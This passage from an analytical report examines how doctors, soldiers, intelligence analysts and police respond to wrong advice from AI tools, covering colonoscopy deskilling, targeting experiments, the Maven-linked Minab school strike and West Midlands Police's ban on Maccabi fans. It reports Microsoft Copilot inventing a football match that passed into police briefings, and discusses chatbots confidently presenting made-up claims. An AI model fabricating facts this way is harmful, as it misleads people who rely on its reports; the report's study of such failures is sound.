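The main measurement of deskilling in medicine comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

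In examinations done without the software, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before it was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A randomised trial of such software found that detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was switched on. If both results hold generally, patients benefit while the software is running but are worse off during unaided examinations than they were before its introduction.

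The Polish study was not randomised, so something else may have changed over the six months. For example, once the software was available, doctors may have used it for patients they thought likely to have adenomas and examined lower-risk patients without it. Detection without the software would then fall even if nobody had lost any skill. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

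There is little other direct evidence. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 22 articles, mostly interview studies of people's attitudes, reviews and opinion pieces. They distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never acquire a skill because the software does the work that would have taught it.

Trainees may be the greater worry. An experienced doctor whose detection rate has slipped still knows what an adenoma looks like and might recover with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with highlighted images may have no independent standard for judging the highlights. Bainbridge thought it impossible to monitor a machine without such a standard. This problem would take years to appear, so a study of experienced doctors over a few months cannot detect it.

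### Evidence of harm to patients

None of the experiments on wrong advice put a patient at risk, because participants read old images, written cases and past records, or spoke to a simulated patient. Radiologists may check more carefully when a patient's treatment depends on their answer, though perhaps not when they have a hundred scans to read by the end of the day.

The clearest sign of harm in routine care comes from an earlier generation of computer-aided mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research on a large screened population, in which screening was less accurate with the software. The score was 0.871 with it and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of women with and without cancer and 0.5 means guesswork. This shows that a tool can make screening worse outside the laboratory, but modern software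 is much better, and the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which physicians received material that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, so the physicians who had it do not seem to have simply copied its assessments. But the similarity of the notes doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

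Sánchez warns against treating the shortage of evidence as proof of safety, because trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom a harm. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about doctors who misused AI.

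These claims are only allegations and may turn out to involve faulty software, careless doctors or neither. Sokol recommends that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Investigators could then distinguish a doctor who examined the evidence and agreed with the software from one who approved its recommendation without checking.

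## How soldiers respond to AI targeting advice

Doctors often follow wrong advice from software. In three recent experiments, soldiers and officer cadets did this less, and in one of them they trusted software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. Reports from real wars are less reassuring. In the worst case, some American staff reportedly trusted targeting software too much before a missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

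### What happens before a commander decides

The software in that case was the Maven Smart System, which the US military runs on Palantir technology. Maven combines images, video and other intelligence, uses computer vision to recognise objects such as vehicles, and helps staff draw up lists of proposed targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that it also picks out the highest priorities and helps choose the weapons. A commander then decides whether to strike. American doctrine reserves that decision for commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

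*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps used Maven to match the work of a targeting cell from the Iraq war with only twenty people, where that cell had needed more than two thousand. Maven also helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

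If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Staff can do much of this work before a war starts, but the checks can go out of date.

The commander's approval also comes late, when the software may already have narrowed the options to one highlighted building, as Talbert warns in *The Triage Trap* (2026).

Recognising an object does not show what it is doing there. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the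 truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people made the fatal mistake of misjudging who was in it.

According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then.

### West Point cadets and friendly aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether future officers act on wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had attended university.

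Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their answer. A ninth of the rounds had no recommendation, and half of the recommendations were wrong. The recommendations came from either an AI or a human analyst, described to participants as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it.

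The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could always work out the right answer from the guide.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
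| Reported "algorithm aversion", as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The estimates of 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%) come from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, so they are the better guide to what happens when a tool fails.

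These rates still include people who already had the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong AI advice led cadets to give up about a tenth of their right answers and members of the public to give up about a third.

The public had a good reason to defer, though. They scored 52% on a task with two possible answers, which is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. The cadets knew the task better, so they had better grounds for rejecting the advice. They were still less likely to be misled after the model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

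The surveys were also three years apart, and people's readiness to follow an AI may well have changed after chatbots came into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues point out that the task was equally hard in both years, because identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology, but this does not rule out such a change. The cadets all came from one American academy, where 45% of those invited completed the survey. The result is consistent with the idea that West Point's training helps, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

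The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when their adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

### Whether the cadets really rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. That conclusion doesn't hold up, because the 44% and 45% seem to include people who already agreed with the AI.

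Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all of them, whatever the cadet had answered first. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516. In 229 of those, the cadet did not change their answer, and the analysis counts all 229 as rejecting correct advice. But a cadet who had correctly called an aircraft friendly before the AI said the same had no reason to change their answer.

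The practice scores allow a rough correction. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, they started out wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds. They switched to the right answer in 29 of those, so they actually rejected good advice in about 30 rounds, or 6% of all those with AI advice. The same calculation gives about 19% for the public. By these estimates, both groups still rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but the cadets made both mistakes less often than the public.

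Kahn and colleagues partly recognise the problem, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They also point out that the experiment could not detect omission errors. Every participant had an aircraft to identify, so nobody could overlook one that the software had failed to flag.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when the researchers added more detailed information.

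This experiment is the closest of the three to actual targeting because it used serving personnel and a realistic screen. But the reported result is the difference in approval between two sources, which shows which one people prefer, not whether they notice a wrong recommendation. If officers approved 90% of the strikes proposed by a colleague and 80% of those proposed by software, but were no better than chance at telling good proposals from bad, they would be averse to the software by this measure and still approve 80% of its mistakes.

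To detect automation bias, a study would have to deliberately include targets that a careful officer should reject, then compare how many were approved with the software and without it. The published summaries don't indicate that any of the advice was wrong. Still, the finding is evidence against the common fear that soldiers approve a strike more readily because a computer proposed it.

For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the extra detail improved decisions. According to the study's abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The explanations also raised approval of the software's proposals to the same level as approval of human ones, which is an improvement only if the additional strikes were sound. Explanations have increased clinicians'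 trust in AI advice whether it was right or wrong, so they may have done the same here.

Approval also varied with personal traits that are irrelevant to whether a target is lawful. According to a reader's summary of the paper, posted in the comments under Schneier's article, men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

### Australian cadets and labels on a video

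Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues deliberately included wrong advice in their experiment for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024 they asked 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, holding a rifle or a camera in some clips and a gun or a phone in others. The cadets aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

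Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software draws around people and things. The labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others. Neither kind made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw over the labels. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. A soldier who has used a reliable system for months would probably react differently.

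Accurate advice could have helped the cadets, who did much worse in one set of clips when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that with clear footage the cadets were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, so they mostly shot the person with the camera. Accurate labels did not noticeably reduce those shootings, so the cadets' behavior looks as much like a failure to use good advice as like healthy resistance to bad advice.

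With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error for that set of clips, correct labels could have raised or lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points from a starting point of 50%.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Military crews have made errors both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of harmful distrust, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

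The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a slightly different account. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder signal, but crew members told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read accurate data. Critics have also blamed the displays, which did not make it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. On this evidence, the crew misread their screens rather than weighing a machine's advice and rejecting it.

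The Patriot cases fit automation bias better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

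The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for defending against a mass missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software misclassified even one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would raise about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

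The Patriot losses are the best-documented case here of soldiers acting on wrong output from a machine. The crews' army had taught them to trust the system, and they had little chance of checking it in a minute, so it would be unfair to blame their credulity.

### The disputed reports about Lavender

In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender, an AI system used by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in Gaza, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. No public investigation has established how the IDF used Lavender there.

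According to Sharma, the IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence sources. Sharma considers it decision support even under that description, because it determines how information reaches its users.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the IDF used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept before a strike.

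The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on which account is right. If officers approved names in 20 seconds because they trusted the software, better training or a minimum review time might have prevented some wrongful deaths. If commanders had accepted a lower probability of being right, an officer who fully understood Lavender's error rate could still have approved the same names. Both accounts could be true, since a commander who accepts more errors has less reason to give officers time to find them.

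### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts of the dead are higher.

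The basic error is not in serious dispute. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base. Just Security describes how, between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. By the time of the strike, anyone could have seen from public satellite images that it was in civilian use.

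An analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

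Maven's part is much less certain. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed their role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

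*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said in March that human error was responsible. Lawfare argues that the fault lay in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

These accounts are compatible. Someone failed to update a record, the software passed the error along, and the people who received the list may have trusted it too much to check. Better software would not necessarily have helped, since even a perfect ranking will include wrong targets if the underlying records are wrong. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore criticises the debate over whether an AI misidentified the school, and argues that such systems amplify existing failures in the targeting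 process.

What would have happened without Maven is less clear. The wrong record would still have existed, and American forces have hit wrong buildings before because of bad intelligence. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. A slower process might have left time to look at a recent image, or might not have reached this building on the first day.

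If their account is right, Minab was a commission error, because staff acted on a wrong recommendation. They did so despite having contrary evidence available, which is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Whether the staff had a reasonable chance to use that evidence depends on how many targets each of them had to review and how long they had, and neither number is public. By 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings, although an official told Egypt Independent that an independent investigation had reached Central Command in April.

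The Minab strike gives some idea of how severe such errors can be, since one unchecked entry on a target list led to more than 150 deaths. That is fewer than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but far more than any single misread scan could cause.

### Why experiments and wars may differ

The cadets in the American and Australian experiments could mostly judge the advice by looking at the aircraft or the stranger themselves. An officer with a list of buildings can't, because checking one entry means finding recent images, comparing them with the record and perhaps asking another agency. The list is therefore more like a suggested category for a mammogram than a label on a video. Radiologists given suggested categories followed wrong advice, which suggests that officers might too.

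As in the medical experiments with planted errors, participants also had little reason to grow complacent. Half of the AI's recommendations in the West Point study were wrong, and the Australian cadets had just heard that the labels were unreliable. A targeting officer may never learn which recommendations were wrong, because nobody counts the dead in most of the buildings that are hit.

The experiments also differ from real targeting work in tempo and fatigue. The West Point cadets were under time pressure, with seconds to look at each aircraft, but they made only ten decisions in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Staff who must fill a strike list through the night have to stay attentive for much longer, and none of the three experiments tested the effect of fatigue.

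Cadets face no consequences for rejecting advice in an experiment, but an officer in a headquarters who delays approving a target may have to justify the delay to a commander who wants more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many potential targets as possible. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from an individual's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

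Real stakes may make people slower to accept a machine's recommendation when civilians are in danger, but quicker when they are in danger themselves. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the software when many civilians might die, so real deaths might make officers even more careful. The Patriot crews thought a missile was coming at them, so firing seemed to be the cautious choice.

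The record of real wars has its own bias because investigators study disasters, not cases where an analyst removed a school from a target list. The Patriot and Minab cases therefore cannot show how often soldiers accept bad recommendations. They do show that soldiers can act on wrong information from a targeting system when they have little time or when nobody checks the system's records. The three experiments did not fully reproduce either condition.

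## What is known about intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts, rather than the officers who approve a strike, usually gather the facts behind it. They collect reports from many sources, judge which are true, and write assessments for others to act on, so a mistake caused by their software can reach people who never see that software. In the best-documented example, police intelligence in England about visiting Israeli football fans included a match that Microsoft's AI assistant had invented.

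### How analysis differs from diagnosis

Intelligence analysts get few chances to learn when a tool is misleading them, because they may never find out whether an estimate was good. An analyst might put the chance of an attack next year at 20%. If no attack comes, the estimate may still have been too high or too low, and an attack wouldn't prove it wrong either. Radiologists can get clearer feedback, since a patient may eventually have a biopsy that settles the diagnosis.

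Sources may also be trying to deceive analysts. An army can park inflatable tanks where satellites will photograph them, and software trained to count tanks may count them. A CSET review of military decision support lists deception, patchy sensor coverage and social media among the things that can skew a system's data. Data on war is also scarce, and no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next. A language model can hide that uncertainty when its output presents wrong information confidently or includes made-up reasons for it.

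How hard an answer is to check depends on the tool. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. One of their examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says users can question it in plain English. To check an answer, an analyst has to find out which feeds it came from and whether each was reliable, rather than just look at a photograph.

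Analysts' errors also spread further than a doctor's wrong diagnosis, which usually harms one patient. A wrong assessment may go to ten offices, and each can copy it into its own papers.

### How a claim loses its origin

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot where an enemy brigade is based, and the chatbot draws on an old news article.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News article | "A local official said in 2022 that the brigade was based at the port" | Nothing |
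| Chatbot's summary | "The brigade is based at the port" | The date and the official |
| Analyst's report | "Reporting indicates that the brigade is based at the port" | The chatbot |
| Commander's briefing | "The brigade is at the port" | Any sign of doubt |

The analyst and the briefer each shortened a sentence, as their jobs require, and nobody in this chain lied. But the commander can no longer tell this claim from one based on last night's satellite image. An invented claim can reach the commander the same way, but anyone who tries to trace it will find no original article.

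The claim can then seem independently confirmed. Suppose a second office repeats it from the first analyst's report, and the commander receives both reports. Before reading them, the commander thought the brigade was as likely to be at the port as somewhere else. The commander also considers such a report four times as likely if the brigade is there as if it isn't. One report should raise the probability to 80%, and two independent reports would raise it to 94%. But the second report is a copy, so the commander should stay at 80%. If the chatbot invented the claim, the commander should go back to 50%.

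### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi supporters in the ground. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether events are safe, had decided on 16 October that they should get no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this.

The force's chief constable at the time, Guildford (2026), described how the false claim spread in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September the force's Intelligence Manager used Microsoft Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The results were emailed that day to the Silver Commander, who drew up the tactical plan and noted them in it. On 17 September the Intelligence Manager presented them at the first Gold meeting, where senior officers set the strategy. The match then appeared in a written report for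 the advisory group's meeting on 24 October. According to that report, Maccabi had played West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

Checking either club's results would have exposed the mistake, and the force had seven weeks to do so. Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, gave its preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. Some of the material in the written report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, so the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. But this claim began with the Intelligence Manager, so sending it through intelligence staff would have helped only if one of them had looked up the match.

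The advisory group did not catch it either. Its chair had asked the police for information robust enough for members to rely on. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the group did not challenge the police evidence enough, but acknowledged that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Each body seems to have assumed that an earlier one had checked the evidence.

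### How much Copilot contributed to the ban

The invented match probably did little to cause the ban. The force had the claim from early September but went on planning to admit away fans. It changed its mind after meeting Dutch police on 1 October about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The advisory group also decided about a week before it received the written report that mentioned West Ham. But the report mattered later, because the group meant to use it to reconsider the ban from scratch.

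Copilot's output about Amsterdam may have done more damage. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder came from a Copilot query. The Gold Commander's letter to the advisory group on 10 October, before the ban, included some information from an AI search. Cooke found that the officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but that the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend.

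Some of the errors were serious. The written report accused Maccabi fans of throwing "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that the one person who had gone into a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The committee did not publish a list of the claims that came from Copilot, so this error may not have come from the software.

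People certainly made some of the mistakes themselves. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment, but found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent.

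This makes the case an imperfect example of automation bias, because officers who already expected trouble from Maccabi fans might have accepted the same claims from a colleague. They also had real reasons for concern, including intelligence about calls in some local communities for people to "arm themselves" before the match. The force might well have recommended a ban without Copilot. The case better illustrates how easily an unchecked claim can pass through several levels of command.

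### The force's changing explanations

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January Guildford said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Three days later Guildford learned that the force had used Copilot, and on 12 January wrote to the committee to correct the record. By then somebody else at the force had told the inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination".

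The force's football officer had also searched Google for Maccabi's last match in Britain, which may be why that search was wrongly blamed. The committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. But staff had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not establishing the facts after the first hearing. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not initially know about it, which would make this a case of curious use if the Intelligence Manager meant well.

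The truth came out because journalists, MPs and inspectors kept asking, and because football results are public. A false claim about a secret meeting would have been much harder to disprove. The invented claim about an ordinary match took four months to trace, so analysts who work on classified subjects have probably repeated invented claims that nobody has traced.

In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is also examining whether Guildford failed to scrutinise the written report properly. These are allegations, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow. Unlike the operators in Elish's cases, the staff member who used AI is not the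 only person facing blame.

### Standards for sources and uncertainty

Intelligence agencies had rules against this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their own judgements. It also defines words of probability numerically, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. A companion directive, 206, requires citations. British police give each piece of intelligence separate grades for the reliability of the source and for how directly the source knows the information.

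An analyst who followed these rules could not treat a chatbot's answer as a source, and would have to find and assess the article or record behind it. For the West Ham claim, the analyst would have found nothing and should not have passed the claim on. Even a note that the claim came from Copilot would have given the Silver Commander a reason to check it.

The rules depend on the analyst's judgement, though. Someone who overtrusts a chatbot may grade its answer as reliable, and a false grade can do more harm than no grade because it reassures later readers. A grade also protects only the readers who see it, so it doesn't help a commander if the briefer copies the sentence without the grade.

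The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that the College of Policing update its guidance to cover AI in intelligence work, and that chief constables put robust quality checks around AI-assisted assessments. The inspectorate also recommends that new guidance for safety advisory groups tell members to declare when they have used AI and to always have a person verify its output.

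A declaration would prevent a report from leaving the chatbot out of the chain of sources, as the analyst's report about the brigade did. Verification is harder to define, because a supervisor could claim to have verified the chatbot's summary after rereading it and finding it plausible. The check would be much more useful if the supervisor had to open the original source.

West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work. In October, police forces in England and Wales were under instructions to pause some other uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, partly because of concerns about accuracy and provenance (Thorne, 2026, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*).

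### Chatbots for defence and intelligence staff

American agencies have given their staff more chatbots. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public information. The annotations should help analysts trace a claim if they follow them. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave about three million military, civilian and contractor staff access to Google's Gemini and later to other commercial models. When it announced the platform, the Pentagon offered all of them free training.

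CSET recommends that armed forces go well beyond offering training by training operators thoroughly in a system's limits, setting formal exams for those involved in lethal operations, and certifying units regularly. A designated officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. These measures suit a system with a defined job. CSET also warns that flexible systems without clear uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse, and a general chatbot is among the most flexible kinds of software. An exam can test whether an analyst knows how one image classifier fails, but it can't cover how a chatbot will fail on every task that three million people might give it.

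Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, shares Green's doubts about human oversight but argues that armed forces are well placed to manage the risk because they control how their people train and work. The US Navy, for instance, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. That instruction makes sense because the Navy has seen many launches and knows at once when one goes wrong. Analysts have no comparable record of a chatbot's judgements about an enemy's intentions, so it is much harder to tell them when to defer to it.

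### What experiments on other people can show

In a 2018 study, the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked British intelligence analysts to judge probabilities. Half had just trained in the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which requires an analyst to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, but the trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combined the answers of several analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

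The result is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking checking routine works. It does not show how analysts respond to advice from software, because the researchers made the adjustments afterwards and no analyst had to accept or reject them.

Research on doctors and soldiers is the best guide to how wrong advice affects intelligence analysts, but only some of it applies to them. Wrong advice misled radiologists most when they could not check it at a glance, and an analyst reading a chatbot's summary is in a similar position. The West Point cadets were better at their task than the public and harder to mislead, so an analyst who knows a country well will probably catch more errors than one who is new to it. The percentages from these studies do not apply to analysts, because the participants had a scan or an aircraft in front of them and the researchers knew the right answer.

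None of those experiments measured what happens when a second person relies on the first person's report. Researchers could test this by planting a false claim in a chatbot's summary, then having one group of analysts write reports from the summary and a second group write briefings from the reports. If 30% of the reports kept the claim and 80% of the briefings based on those reports repeated it, 24% of all briefings would contain it. Repeating the experiment with a source label on every sentence would show how many of those errors the labels prevent.

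## Police errors with face recognition and other AI leads

In cases made public by December 2026, American police arrested at least 17 people after face-recognition software suggested the wrong person. These errors are easier to trace than those of intelligence analysts, because someone jailed over a crime in a state they have never visited has a strong reason to prove the mistake. In more than half of the known cases, a witness also picked the wrong person from a set of photographs, which made the match look more reliable than it was.

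### How a face search works

Suppose a shop's camera records a thief. A police analyst loads a still from the video, called the probe image, into face recognition software. The software converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, scores their similarity, and lists the closest faces. The analyst compares these candidates with the probe image by eye and may send one name to a detective. The detective should then look for evidence that this person committed the theft, but often goes straight to a photo lineup.

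ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over one of the wrongful arrests, explains why the list can mislead. The list shows the closest faces in the database even when the database has no photo of the thief, in which case every candidate is wrong. Florida's shared police system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Even if only one stranger's photo in a million looked enough like the thief to score 93%, FACES would contain about 38 such photos.

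A 93% score therefore does not mean a 93% chance that the police have the right person, though it is easily read that way. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office itself described the score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*.

### Why a lineup can repeat the software's mistake

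In a photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. This is a useful test when police found the suspect through other evidence, such as a fingerprint, because an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. But face-recognition software picks people because they look like the culprit. Officers then choose fillers who resemble the suspect but usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, warns in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* that victims are very likely to pick the lookalike.

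Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the detective initially thought the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty, a pick by the witness should raise that to 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the same pick should raise it only to 55%.

### Robert Dillon and the regular customer

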